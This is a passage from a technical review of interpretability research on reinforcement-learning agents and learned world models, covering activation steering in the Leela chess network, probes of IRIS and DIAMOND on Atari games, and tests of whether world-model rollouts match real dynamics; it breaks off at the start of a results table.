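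The researchers then computed the direction in activation space that most increases the final policy's preference for reducing threats. They subtracted a vector in this direction from the layer 13 activations, scaled to half the activations' average length. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the direction or strength. On the general set, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost.

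### Does the recovery show that safety was the cause?

Random directions helped much less, so disturbing the network arbitrarily does not explain the result. A more plausible alternative explanation is that steering makes Leela favour captures, checks and sacrifices, whether or not they are risky. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with one of these moves, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead.

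To test this alternative, Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each of 31 concepts separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other moves. Concepts that separated them better also tended to recover more forgotten puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45. But three of the four safety-related concepts recovered more puzzles than this correlation predicts, so a preference for certain types of move probably explains only part of the effect.

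On the general set, steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These percentages imply that about 280 of the 519 puzzles gained had been forgotten, while in about 240 the correct move had never ranked first at any layer. Steering therefore does more than restore a move that an earlier layer preferred. Some of those 240 solutions may have been present in the activations without ranking first, but steering could also have produced them by making the network favor attacking moves more.

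Steering at layer 2 gives clearer evidence that late computation suppresses correct moves. It recovered 240 forgotten puzzles while barely changing the middle layers' policies, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared in the final layer. A safety preference may plausibly cause the suppression, but this is less certain because the Stockfish scores are only stand-ins for whatever Leela represents. Sandmann and colleagues also have not worked out how the network implements such a preference, and they tested for causes in only one network, although other Leela networks forget puzzles too.

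Nobody has shown that steering improves ordinary play. The researchers computed the steering direction from ordinary positions but measured its effects only on puzzles, which always have a winning move and often reward a sacrifice. In most positions, giving up a queen gains nothing in return. A fair test would have the steered network play full games against the original. The final layer's large gain in Elo suggests that its adjustments usually help, even if they do harm in these puzzles.

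### A working mechanism may not decide the move

Look-ahead can affect the network's output without deciding the move. Suppose a sacrifice and a retreat both start with a score of 0. Look-ahead adds 3 to the sacrifice's score and later layers subtract 5, so the sacrifice ends at −2 and the network retreats. Without look-ahead, the sacrifice would end at −5 and the network would still retreat. Removing look-ahead lowers the log odds of the sacrifice by 3, which is a large causal effect, but does not change the move.

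Patching and cutting links can therefore show that a mechanism contributes to an output without showing that it explains the choice. To explain it, researchers also need to know what else affects the output and whether removing the mechanism changes the action, and they need to test cases where the agent fails. Leela missed about 1,140 puzzles in the general set, and the figures above imply that an earlier layer had ranked the right move first in about 450 of them. Someone who looked only at the final move would wrongly conclude that the network had never favoured the solution in those cases.

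The reward signal does not seem to be at fault. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, the search gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of the visits. These positions probably never came up in training, but if they had, the policy's target would have favoured the solution.

Even a complete explanation of the policy would not always be enough to predict the full program's move, because the program normally searches too. The table shows how often the program plays the correct move when its search uses the policy from the final output or from layer 13.

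| Positions searched | Forgotten: final policy | Forgotten: layer 13 | Solved: final policy | Solved: layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 100% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 99.99% |

If the program evaluates only one position, it plays the policy's top move, but with more positions it can try the sacrifice and evaluate the result, for which the value estimate is usually correct. The final layer's preference for a safer move therefore mostly delays the right answer.

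## What do latent world models represent?

Unlike the Sokoban and chess networks, a latent world model is trained to predict what comes next. Representing the ball's position would help it predict the next screen of Pong, so researchers probe its activations for such quantities. The method comes from work on Othello sequence models, which were trained only to predict moves but encode the board in their activations. A probe can show that a quantity is present, but showing that the model computed it, or that its predictions depend on it, requires further controls and interventions.

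### Finding the ball in Breakout

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each 64 × 64 image into 16 tokens, one for each cell of a 4 × 4 grid, and a ten-layer transformer predicts the tokens of the next image. DIAMOND generates the next image by gradually removing noise. It has no separate latent state, so Zhang probed the layers of its denoising network, which shrinks the image in stages to a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck, and then enlarges it again. Skip connections carry detail around the bottleneck.

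Zhang recorded activations for 10,000 frames per game, took the true positions and scores from the console's memory, and fitted a linear probe and a small neural-network probe to each layer. The table shows R² on held-out frames of Breakout, using the best layer of each model.

| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
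| Shuffled answers | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, neural probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, neural probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

An R² of 0.85 means the typical error is √0.15, or about 39%, of the ball's usual spread around its average position. For the vertical position in IRIS, the typical error is about 65% of that spread. Linear probes did better in Pong, with an R² for the ball of 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND. Zhang suggests this is because Pong's screen is simpler.

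### What the controls rule out

The probe scores for the paddle and the points display are nearly perfect, but they are weak evidence about what the models represent. A linear probe can read both quantities from raw pixels, so a model that copied its input would score just as well. The ball is more informative because a linear probe can't recover it from the pixels.

Even for the ball, the controls are hard to interpret. Scores far below zero, such as −1.31, mean that the control probes learned chance patterns that produced bad predictions on new frames. The untrained network scored −1.14 for the paddle, although the paddle is clearly visible in the image it received. Its failure on the ball may therefore also be due to a badly fitted probe rather than missing information. Zhang reports only one score per control, so there is no comparison with a neural probe on raw pixels.

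The shuffled answers contain no pattern that carries over to new frames, so even a very powerful probe should fail on them. This means the control doesn't show how much such a probe could learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a stricter control for language models. They gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these labels only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels. The table shows their results for identifying parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs.

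| Probe | Real task | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe is hardly better at the real task, but it can memorize almost any labels. Zhang's "selectivity gap" is instead the neural probe's R² minus the linear probe's. It is at most 0.06 for IRIS and 0.10 for DIAMOND in Breakout, and Zhang concludes that the representations are approximately linear. This isn't true of every layer. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, the linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position and the neural probe scored 0.91.

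How the scores vary between layers also depends on the design. In IRIS, the encoder that produces the tokens already reached 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, and the transformer raised this only to 0.85. Almost everything the probe found therefore came from compressing the image, before any prediction. Zhang suggests that the transformer deals with change over time, which probes on single frames cannot test. In DIAMOND, linear scores started below zero, peaked at the bottleneck and then fell. Zhang attributes this to the skip connections, which let detail bypass the bottleneck, so that only the bottleneck has to summarize the scene. The drop after the bottleneck was much smaller in Pong.

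Small differences in probe accuracy between layers also call for caution. Hewitt and Liang found that probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from a language model's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

### A quantity can be readable but unused

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a network needs the information that a probe finds. They removed the information from the activations *h* by deleting the part that lies along the probe's weights *w*:

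h′ = h − (h · w) w / ‖w‖²

They repeated this with new probes until none did appreciably better than guessing the most common answer, and then tested whether the network could still perform its original task. In BERT, a language model, a probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word starts a phrase. Removing this information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing information about broad parts of speech reduced accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 89.7%. Across six properties, how well a probe could read a property did not predict how much removing it hurt word prediction.

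The comparison with random directions is essential. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for grammatical relations. Removing 779 directions with the original method reduced word-prediction accuracy to 8.7%, but removing 779 random directions reduced it to 4.7%, so the drop was no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. A newer method removed only 41 directions and reduced accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for random ones, which is much better evidence that BERT uses them.

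Removing information from a network shows whether the network needs it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that patching instead tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

Zhang used a different test, shifting the activations in IRIS's fifth transformer layer along a probe's direction, h′ = h + αw. Larger shifts changed the predicted tokens more (correlation of at least 0.96), and Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations. But larger shifts in almost any direction would probably change the output more, and the paper reports no comparison with random directions. It also doesn't report whether the predicted ball moved the way the shift implied.

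The effects were also small. At α = 40, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions was 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle. If two tokens were equally likely before the push, these divergences would correspond to one token's probability rising from 50% to about 53% for the ball and about 63% for the paddle.

In a separate test, Zhang replaced each of the 16 tokens in turn with zeros, an average or a random token. All three replacements ranked the tokens' importance in nearly the same order. In Breakout, the token covering part of the score and bricks mattered most, and replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens. This is better evidence that the model uses the information in its tokens, but it concerns regions of the screen rather than quantities. A model that has to reproduce the whole screen needs the bricks and the score whether or not they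 matter for playing. A token's importance was only moderately correlated with its distance from the ball in Breakout (about 0.56) and hardly at all in Pong (0.13).

### Following an edit through a rollout

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, set a stricter standard by requiring that, after they edited the hidden state to change a velocity, the model's predictions match what the simulator showed for the new velocity. Their recurrent model predicts how two discs move and collide in a square arena, and its hidden state has 192 numbers. They compared 1,024 pairs of runs that differed only in one disc's velocity at a chosen moment, and found four directions that captured most of the difference between the hidden states. They then used a linear formula to calculate what to add to the hidden state for any requested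 change of velocity. They made this edit once and let the model predict 12 more steps without new observations.

Two of three newly trained models passed. The third succeeded in only 71% of the cases without collisions. Random patches of the same size failed in all three models.

The same approach did not work for position. After a disc's position changed, all three models passed the basic accuracy test with the intended patch, but they also passed with a random patch and with no patch. The shifts, at most 0.2 in an arena about 10 units wide, may have been too small for the test to detect.

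In September 2026, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, examined what happens to a velocity patch after it enters the model. For a small change δ₀ to the hidden state, the change after *k* steps is approximately

δₖ ≈ Jₖ₋₁ … J₁ J₀ δ₀

Each *J* is a matrix of derivatives that describes how one step of the model transforms small changes. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and every step rotates changes by 90 degrees. After one step, a change of (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), and someone who checks only the original direction will miss it.

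The result was similar in the disc model. After one step, only 0.8% to 13.7% of the squared size of the change remained in the original four directions. (Four random directions out of 192 would contain about 2% on average.) But 87% to 97% was in the four directions that the formula predicted, and still was after 12 steps. When Chen and Liu restarted the model with the predicted change instead of the actual one, it kept between 74% and 103% of the patch's improvement. They found the same pattern in a recurrent network of a different design.

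A direction that controls velocity at one moment may therefore be the wrong one to read or edit a few steps later. The four directions can be used to introduce a velocity change, but they aren't a self-contained summary of the model's state. The formula is also only approximate for full-sized patches. When Chen and Liu used it to predict the patch's total effect on the next eight steps, the median error ranged from 19% to 116% of that effect.

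This model receives numbers instead of images, and the tests involved no actions, so IRIS and DIAMOND may behave differently. Liu and Chen cite work on video encoders, where the direction of motion can also be spread over many activations.

### Tools for comparing world models

Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026) write in *One Lens, Many Worlds* that researchers usually rewrite their analyses for every architecture because tools made for language models don't handle actions or rollouts. The paper's open-source software, WorldModelLens, gives every model the same four functions: encode an observation, predict the next state, provide an initial state and sample a latent state. Decoders, reward heads and other parts are optional. Researchers can record or overwrite an activation at a chosen step and then replay the rollout. They could run the same probes and random-direction controls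 on DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and IRIS.

So far, Challagundla and colleagues have demonstrated it in depth only on I-JEPA, a model that predicts hidden parts of an image in latent space and uses no actions. They ranked image patches by how much attention the model gave them and by how much they mattered according to a gradient method. The two rankings agreed only weakly, and in three of the four layers the agreement was indistinguishable from zero. This calls for caution about another of Zhang's findings, that individual attention heads in IRIS focus on particular regions of the screen. Zhang suggests that these heads share the work of tracking objects.

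The software is at an early stage, and some of its models are reimplementations rather than the published networks. It does not yet include MuZero.

### What MuZero keeps

MuZero's latent states only have to support its predictions of rewards, values and its own policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can therefore invent whatever internal rules make its planning most accurate.

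de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained MuZero on MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to escape a valley. The state consists of the car's position and velocity, and the latent state had four numbers. Before training, all latent states were almost the same. Afterwards they formed a bent sheet that largely preserved the original layout of positions and velocities. This is not very surprising, since the encoder receives both quantities. The distortions are more informative. Two states can have similar positions and velocities but very different values, for example if one car just makes it out and the other rolls back. MuZero placed such states far apart.

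de Vries and colleagues also compared two ways of following the same run. They encoded each real observation, and they encoded only the first one and applied the transition function repeatedly. The two paths ended up in different regions of the latent space, because nothing in MuZero's training requires them to match. A probe fitted to encoded states may therefore fail on predicted ones, even if both contain the same information.

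Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero together with a decoder that turns latent states into images. In Go, the decoder reproduced familiar positions accurately. In Atari games, it often blurred small moving objects, and in Breakout it left out the ball. The agent trained with the decoder still scored 359 in Breakout, compared with 383 for one trained without it. It could hardly have reached that score without some information about the ball, so a decoder's failure to show something doesn't prove that the latent state lacks it.

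In the board game Gomoku, MuZero's search sometimes explored impossible moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point or playing on after the game had ended. The boards decoded from its latent states became blurry, but the value estimates stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. The latent states apparently encoded who had won more reliably than where the stones were.

Adding a decoder also changes what the model learns. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that training MuZero to reconstruct observations barely affected its performance but made its model more accurate. The images from Guei and colleagues may therefore show information that MuZero would not represent if it were trained without a decoder.

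Even MuZero's predictions of future reward are reliable only for behaviour similar to that in its training data. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that the model became less accurate as the policy it evaluated differed more from the one that had collected its data. MuZero can still plan with this model because its search favours actions to which its policy already assigns high probability, and the model is more accurate for those actions.

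### When the ball disappears

Zhang's probes used real frames, so they don't show whether a model keeps track of the ball in the frames it generates. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five agents with different world models, including DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, then froze the world models and let an outside policy play inside them. Rollouts with the agents' own policies had looked consistent, but with the outside policy, DreamerV3 lost the ball, DIAMOND lost the player's paddle, and a third model reversed the ball's direction for no reason.

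Lu and colleagues also trained new policies entirely inside the frozen models and tested them in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21. For DIAMOND, the original agent scored 19.7 and the new policy scored −9.6. For DreamerV3, the scores were −5.5 and −20.9. Each model came from a single training run, and Zhang probed a different copy of DIAMOND. Still, the results suggest that a model can encode the ball well in real frames but lose it in the frames it generates.

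One reason may be the ball's size. If a ball covers 4 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 × 64 image, losing it adds very little to the average error. Lu and colleagues added a penalty for errors in the ball's pixels alone and retrained the world models on a fixed set of recorded games. For four of the five designs, policies trained inside these world models scored 5.8 to 12.0 points higher than policies trained inside world models that learned from the same games without the penalty. The penalty did not help the fifth design, STORM, whose main problem was that it responded poorly to actions. Even the best of these policies had an average score of only −1.0.

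## Do a world model's imagined consequences match real ones?

The Pong models that lost the ball made a visible mistake, but many prediction errors don't show up in a picture or in the agent's score. Researchers look for these errors by running the same actions in the model and in the environment and comparing the results.

### Two conditions for a faithful model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider turn this comparison into a definition. Let *f* be the environment's true transition, *g* the function that turns a state into an observation, *h* the encoder and f̂ the learned transition. Encoding the observation of a state *s* gives the latent state r(s) = h(g(s)). The model is faithful if *r* never gives two different states the same latent state and if, for every state and action,

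f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

On the left, the model encodes the state and then predicts the step, while on the right, the step really happens and the model encodes the result. Suppose an encoder represents squares 1, 2 and 3 of the corridor as 10, 20 and 30. A real step right from square 2 leads to square 3, so f̂(20, right) must be 30. If the transition function outputs 26, the model isn't faithful.

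To measure how well a model meets this equation, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider start an open-loop rollout at the beginning of a recorded episode and feed in the recorded actions. After *H* steps, they compare the predicted latent state ẑ with the latent state *z* that the encoder computes from what really happened:

LRC(H) = R²(z_H, ẑ_H)

This score is called latent rollout consistency (LRC). A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon, and a model that always predicts the average latent state scores 0%.

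A model can also get a high score by discarding information. Suppose the corridor's wall colour varies between episodes but stays fixed within each one, and the encoder keeps only the colour. A transition function that predicts no change then has an LRC of 100%, even though the latent state doesn't contain the agent's position. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also train probes to decode the true state from the latent state.

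Decoding cannot replace LRC either. One experiment used the true simulator of a simple task for planning and added noise to its transitions. Probes still decoded the state perfectly, because the noise didn't affect the representation, but the reward fell along with LRC. With noise in the encoder and exact transitions, LRC collapsed, but decoding stayed accurate and the reward could stay high.

In *IMPLY*, Mehta and Baviskar (2026) found a similar weakness in checks that only compare a model's predictions with one another. They had each model predict how far a box would slide when a puck hit it at five different speeds, then looked for the mass and friction that best explained all five predictions. A stand-in model that ignored the box and always predicted a typical slide had a disagreement score of 0.006, against 0.005 for the true simulator, because the mass and friction of a typical box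 explained all its predictions. When they also included two observed pushes of the actual box, the stand-in's score rose to 0.165, while the simulator's rose only to 0.006.

The same thing happened with a learned video model. Mehta and Baviskar gave it example pushes of either the right box or a different one. The check without observed pushes favoured the right examples for 52% of boxes, which is chance level, while the check that used observed pushes did so for 73%. LRC is less exposed to this problem because it uses real observations, but only as represented by the model's own encoder.

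### High reward with poor rollouts

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel (LeWM), which Maes and colleagues introduced in 2026. LeWM learns to predict its own next latent state from recorded images and actions, without rewards or a decoder. A separate planner then searches for actions that lead towards a goal.

The three tasks were swinging up a pendulum (Pendulum), swinging up a pole by moving the cart it hangs from (CartPole), and touching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher). Each task has deterministic dynamics and a full state of only three to six numbers. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider chose simple tasks because a model that fails on them is unlikely to be accurate on harder ones. For each task, they trained four copies of each model on the true state and four on images, then measured LRC on 1,000 episodes of random actions.

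DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards with image inputs despite very low LRC. On CartPole, the decoded predictions of all three image-based models diverged from the real path within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time.

Part of the problem was velocity, which a single image does not show. The probes' errors were mostly 0–7% of the error of a control trained on shuffled answers for positions, but 3–22% for velocities. To test whether this caused the poor rollouts, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained new CartPole models whose encoders also received the true velocities, though the models had to predict without them during the rollout. The table shows LRC after ten steps.

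| Model | True state | Images | Images and velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 37.9% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 80.8% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Velocities helped TD-MPC2 a lot and LeWM a little, but did not help DreamerV3. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest this may be because DreamerV3 receives the velocities when it encodes an observation but not when it predicts without one.

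Better short-term predictions did not reliably lead to more reward. LeWM had the highest LRC in every column, but its reward was 151 from images and 178 with velocities added, compared with 757 from the true state. Swinging up the pole takes longer than 30 steps, so accurate predictions over a few steps may not be enough to plan it.

Another experiment shows that having the state information in the input is not enough either. The researchers scrambled the CartPole state with an invertible function and trained LeWM on the result. LeWM solved the task with one layer of scrambling but failed with two or three, although the input still determined the state exactly.

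The comparison may favour LeWM, whose training data included episodes of random actions like those in the test. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from their own increasingly skilled behaviour, so the test may have taken them into less familiar states. The results still show that a high reward doesn't guarantee accurate rollouts.

### Accurate rewards, inaccurate consequences

Reward predictions can also look good while other predictions fail. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compares five published TD-MPC2 models of different sizes on Cheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot runs. Vakalis fitted probes to read task-relevant quantities from the latent state, rolled each model forward, and compared the decoded predictions with what the same actions did in the simulator. This comparison gives a single score called operator error.

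Across the five models, those with higher operator error generally earned lower returns, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The ranking by return was the reverse of the ranking by error, except that two neighbours were swapped. Reward prediction error stayed between 0.03 and 0.09. The largest model was among the best at predicting reward, but it had the worst operator error and its return collapsed.

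Vakalis also ranked the models by how badly their values violated the Bellman equation. This ranking agreed only weakly with operator error (0.30), but it agreed perfectly with a version of operator error restricted to what matters for value. The full operator error therefore seems to include errors in quantities that value predictions leave unconstrained. The evidence comes from only five related models on one task, and a correlation does not establish that the bad predictions caused the low returns.

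### An audit with three gates

Operator error can be high because the latent state lacks a quantity or because the transition function changes it wrongly. To separate these faults, Vakalis designed an audit with three tests, called gates:

1. **Capture.** Fit a linear probe to encoded real observations. Can it read the chosen quantity from new ones?
2. **Real effect.** From the same starting state, take different actions in the environment and encode the outcomes. Can the probe detect the difference that the actions made?
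3. **Propagation.** Run the same actions in the model. Does the probe find the same difference in the predicted latent states?

The third result means little unless a model passes the first two checks. On Cheetah, the chosen quantity was the speed of the robot's torso after five steps. Each model was tested on 96 groups of situations, and each group had three starting states and six comparisons between motor commands.

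The table gives R² for each gate. For predicted effects, a score below zero is worse than predicting that the action makes no difference.

| Task and model | Capture | Real effect | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, three LeWM models | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, five PreJEPA models | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, three LeWM models | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

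The LeWM models on Cheetah responded to actions. The overall change in their latent states pointed in nearly the same direction as the real change, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 means the same direction. But the part of the change that the probe uses to estimate speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. For example, if the real change is (10, 1) and the model predicts (10, −2), the two are similar overall. But if the second number encodes speed, the predicted effect on speed has the wrong sign and is twice the size.

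These figures roughly account for the very low scores. If the predicted effects are unrelated to the real ones and *k* times as large, their squared error is (1 + *k*²) times that of predicting no effect. R² is then 1 − (1 + *k*²) = −*k*², which is −2.9 for *k* = 1.7 and −6.8 for *k* = 2.6.

The Cheetah result has two weaknesses. The probe detected only a small part of the real effects, with scores of 0.13 to 0.20. It may also misread predicted latent states if they encode speed along a different direction than encoded observations do, much as the velocity direction shifted during the disc model's rollouts. But the same mismatch could also affect a planner that compares predicted latent states with an encoded goal.

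PreJEPA, which predicts the features of a fixed, pretrained image encoder, did not show the severe failure. Its predicted effects shrank almost to nothing, so they were about as accurate as predicting no effect. In Finger Spin, where a simulated finger spins an object on a hinge, one LeWM model failed severely and two predicted part of the effect. For all 11 models, the probe was less accurate on predicted outcomes than on real ones.

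What researchers find in a model also depends on which part they read. After each observation, DreamerV3 computes a probability distribution, called the posterior, over a set of discrete variables and draws a sample from it. Vakalis tried to read the current task quantities from six parts of the model at four checkpoints. Only the posterior's logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, passed at every checkpoint. The sample, the most probable values and the recurrent state always failed, and even 1,024 samples did not fully replace the logits. Someone who reads only a sampled state could therefore wrongly conclude that DreamerV3 lacks the information. Vakalis did not test whether DreamerV3 predicts the effects of actions correctly.

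### Why LeWM looks better on one measure and worse on the other

On Cheetah, LeWM's operator error was 0.38, less than half of TD-MPC2's 0.84, even though LeWM learned without a reward signal. But LeWM models also produced the worst predicted effects in the audit.

These results can both be true because operator error measures the error in predicted outcomes, while the audit measures the error in predicted differences between outcomes. Suppose a weaker push gives the robot a final speed of 5.0 and a stronger push gives it 5.1, but the model predicts 5.1 and 4.9, respectively. Each prediction is within 4% of the true speed, but the predicted effect of pushing harder is −0.2, while the real effect is +0.1. Most of the final speed comes from the starting speed, which is the same for both outcomes and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

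The measures also compare LeWM with different baselines. LeWM had lower operator error than TD-MPC2, though the two models received different kinds of input. In the audit, LeWM did worse than predicting no effect. The audit cannot show whether TD-MPC2 predicts effects better than LeWM, because three newly trained TD-MPC2 models failed the first or second gate in every test. The predicted difference is usually the more relevant measure for choosing between two actions.

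### Can disagreement between models reveal an error?

Checking every imagined action in the real environment is impractical. A common substitute is an ensemble, a set of models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. If their predictions differ, the data probably did not contain enough information to determine the answer.

Disagreement predicts error best near the training data. Disagreement among the five PreJEPA models had a rank correlation of 0.68 with prediction error when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.03 when the actions were random. Vakalis then combined disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data. This ranked PreJEPA's errors slightly better, but the same formula lowered the correlation from 0.78 to 0.76 for TD-MPC2 and from 0.42 to 0.39 for LeWM.

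Long rollouts cause another problem. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied models with Dreamer's recurrent design on four control tasks, with five training runs per task. They measured uncertainty as the disagreement among five extra networks that predict the next latent state. They started 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states, let the policy choose actions from the predicted latent states, and ran the same actions in the simulator.

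When rollouts started from unfamiliar states, disagreement among the five networks was high at first but quickly fell to the level of familiar states, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. Berger and colleagues explain this as a pull towards familiar parts of the latent space. For example, a simulated walker might stumble in reality while the model predicts a return to the normal gait from its training data. Once the rollout looks normal, all five networks agree on the next step, so their disagreement no longer reflects the earlier mistake.

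Berger and colleagues saw this pull in two-dimensional pictures of the rollouts, and they treat it as an observation rather than a definitive finding. They measured the growing error and falling disagreement directly. The models also overestimated the reward that the same actions earned in the simulator. Dreamer trains its actor on such rollouts, so the actor could learn to be overconfident, but they did not measure how much this affects the final policy.

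Low disagreement is therefore better evidence that the next predicted step is accurate than that a whole imagined rollout is accurate. In models that predict physical states directly, rollouts from unfamiliar states tend to become unstable and disagreement tends to rise, which makes inaccurate rollouts easier to notice.

### Does a controller need an accurate model?

One reply to these results is that a controller's model only needs to lead to good actions. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes the Dreamer family's criterion for a latent state as whether it supports behaviour, rather than whether it predicts future observations. On this view, a model may drop any part of the state that doesn't matter for reward. Value equivalence formalizes this idea.

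You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, show which errors can hurt a planner. Let D(u) be the true cost of a plan *u*, measured as the distance from the goal at the end, and D̂(u) the cost that the model predicts. The planner picks the plan û with the lowest predicted cost, while the best plan is u*. Then

D(û) − D(u*) ≤ 2 max |D̂(u) − D(u)|

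where the maximum is over all the plans the planner considers. To see why, call this largest error *e*. The true cost of the chosen plan is at most its predicted cost plus *e*. Its predicted cost is no higher than that of the best plan, because the planner chose it. The predicted cost of the best plan is in turn at most its true cost plus *e*, so the planner loses at most 2e.

| Plan | True cost | Model 1 | Model 2 |
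|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1.1 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 4.1 |
| C | 9 | 11 | 0.5 |

In this invented example, model 1 is wrong by 2 about every plan but still ranks the best one first. Model 2 is almost exact for plans A and B but ranks C, the worst, first. If the recorded data contain only situations like A and B, model 2 will look more accurate in tests. A planner is likely to run into such an error because it searches for low predicted costs, which can lead it to states the data never covered. In planning experiments, You et al. found that one-step prediction error did not explain a 14-point spread in success between training seeds.

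Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, trained LeWM further to test whether planning success improves as one-step prediction error falls. In PushT, a block-pushing task, the first extra pass through the data cut the error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Over the next four passes, the error kept falling but success stayed about the same. Across the 15 checkpoints from these five passes, the correlation between error and success was −0.01.

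The task was hard enough to show improvement. When the block started where training data were sparse, success began at 80.0%, rose to 89.2% after the first pass and ended at 87.5%. In TwoRoom, where an agent moves between two rooms through a door, further training cut the one-step error by 93% without a detectable gain in planning. Cheung and He note that a single evaluation cannot detect differences smaller than about four to seven percentage points, so they could have missed small gains.

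A planner can also fail when the predictions are good. LeWM's usual planner scores a plan by the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the latent state of the goal. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) found that in TwoRoom this distance levels off as two positions get farther apart, and eventually shrinks. A plan that moves away from the goal can therefore get a better score. A linear probe could still read the agent's position almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99.

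Singh left the world model unchanged and replaced the planner's objective with a network trained to estimate how many steps separate two images. Success on distant goals rose from 26% to 98%. On the weights that LeWM's developers released, the same kind of objective raised success only from 14% to 34%, while planning with the distance between decoded positions achieved 70%. Singh attributes the smaller gain to less accurate predictions, which fell outside the range the network was trained on. The study covers one environment, with one training seed per model.

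Low reward therefore doesn't prove that a model is inaccurate. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider partly avoided this problem by giving LeWM's planner a cost function based on the decoded physical state, with which it earned more reward than with the latent distance.

In simple tasks, a learned model can be accurate enough for its planner. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that planning with an ensemble of learned models matched planning with the true dynamics when both had the same search budget. The returns were −177 and −184 on a pendulum task, and 159 and 151 on a cart-and-pole task.

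Even when a model's errors leave the agent's choice unchanged, its rollouts can still mislead a person who reads them as forecasts.

### Learning more accurate dynamics

Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) report in *world2vec* that a small model can learn accurate rollouts from images without rewards. Two of the four authors also wrote the paper that defines faithful world models.

Their method makes two main changes to the usual training. First, it trains on rollouts of 10 to 40 steps instead of single steps. An error that grows by 5% per step is more than four times as large after 30 steps, and one-step training never measures this growth. Second, the network predicts how fast the latent state changes, and the model adds this change to the current state:

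ẑ_next = z + Δt · f̂(z, a)

Δt is the length of a step. An extra term in the training objective keeps the encoder from giving every observation the same latent state. The table shows results for two versions with different extra terms. LRC is an average over the three tasks after one second, and the other columns show reward out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Model | LRC | Pendulum | Reacher | CartPole |
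|---|---|---|---|---|
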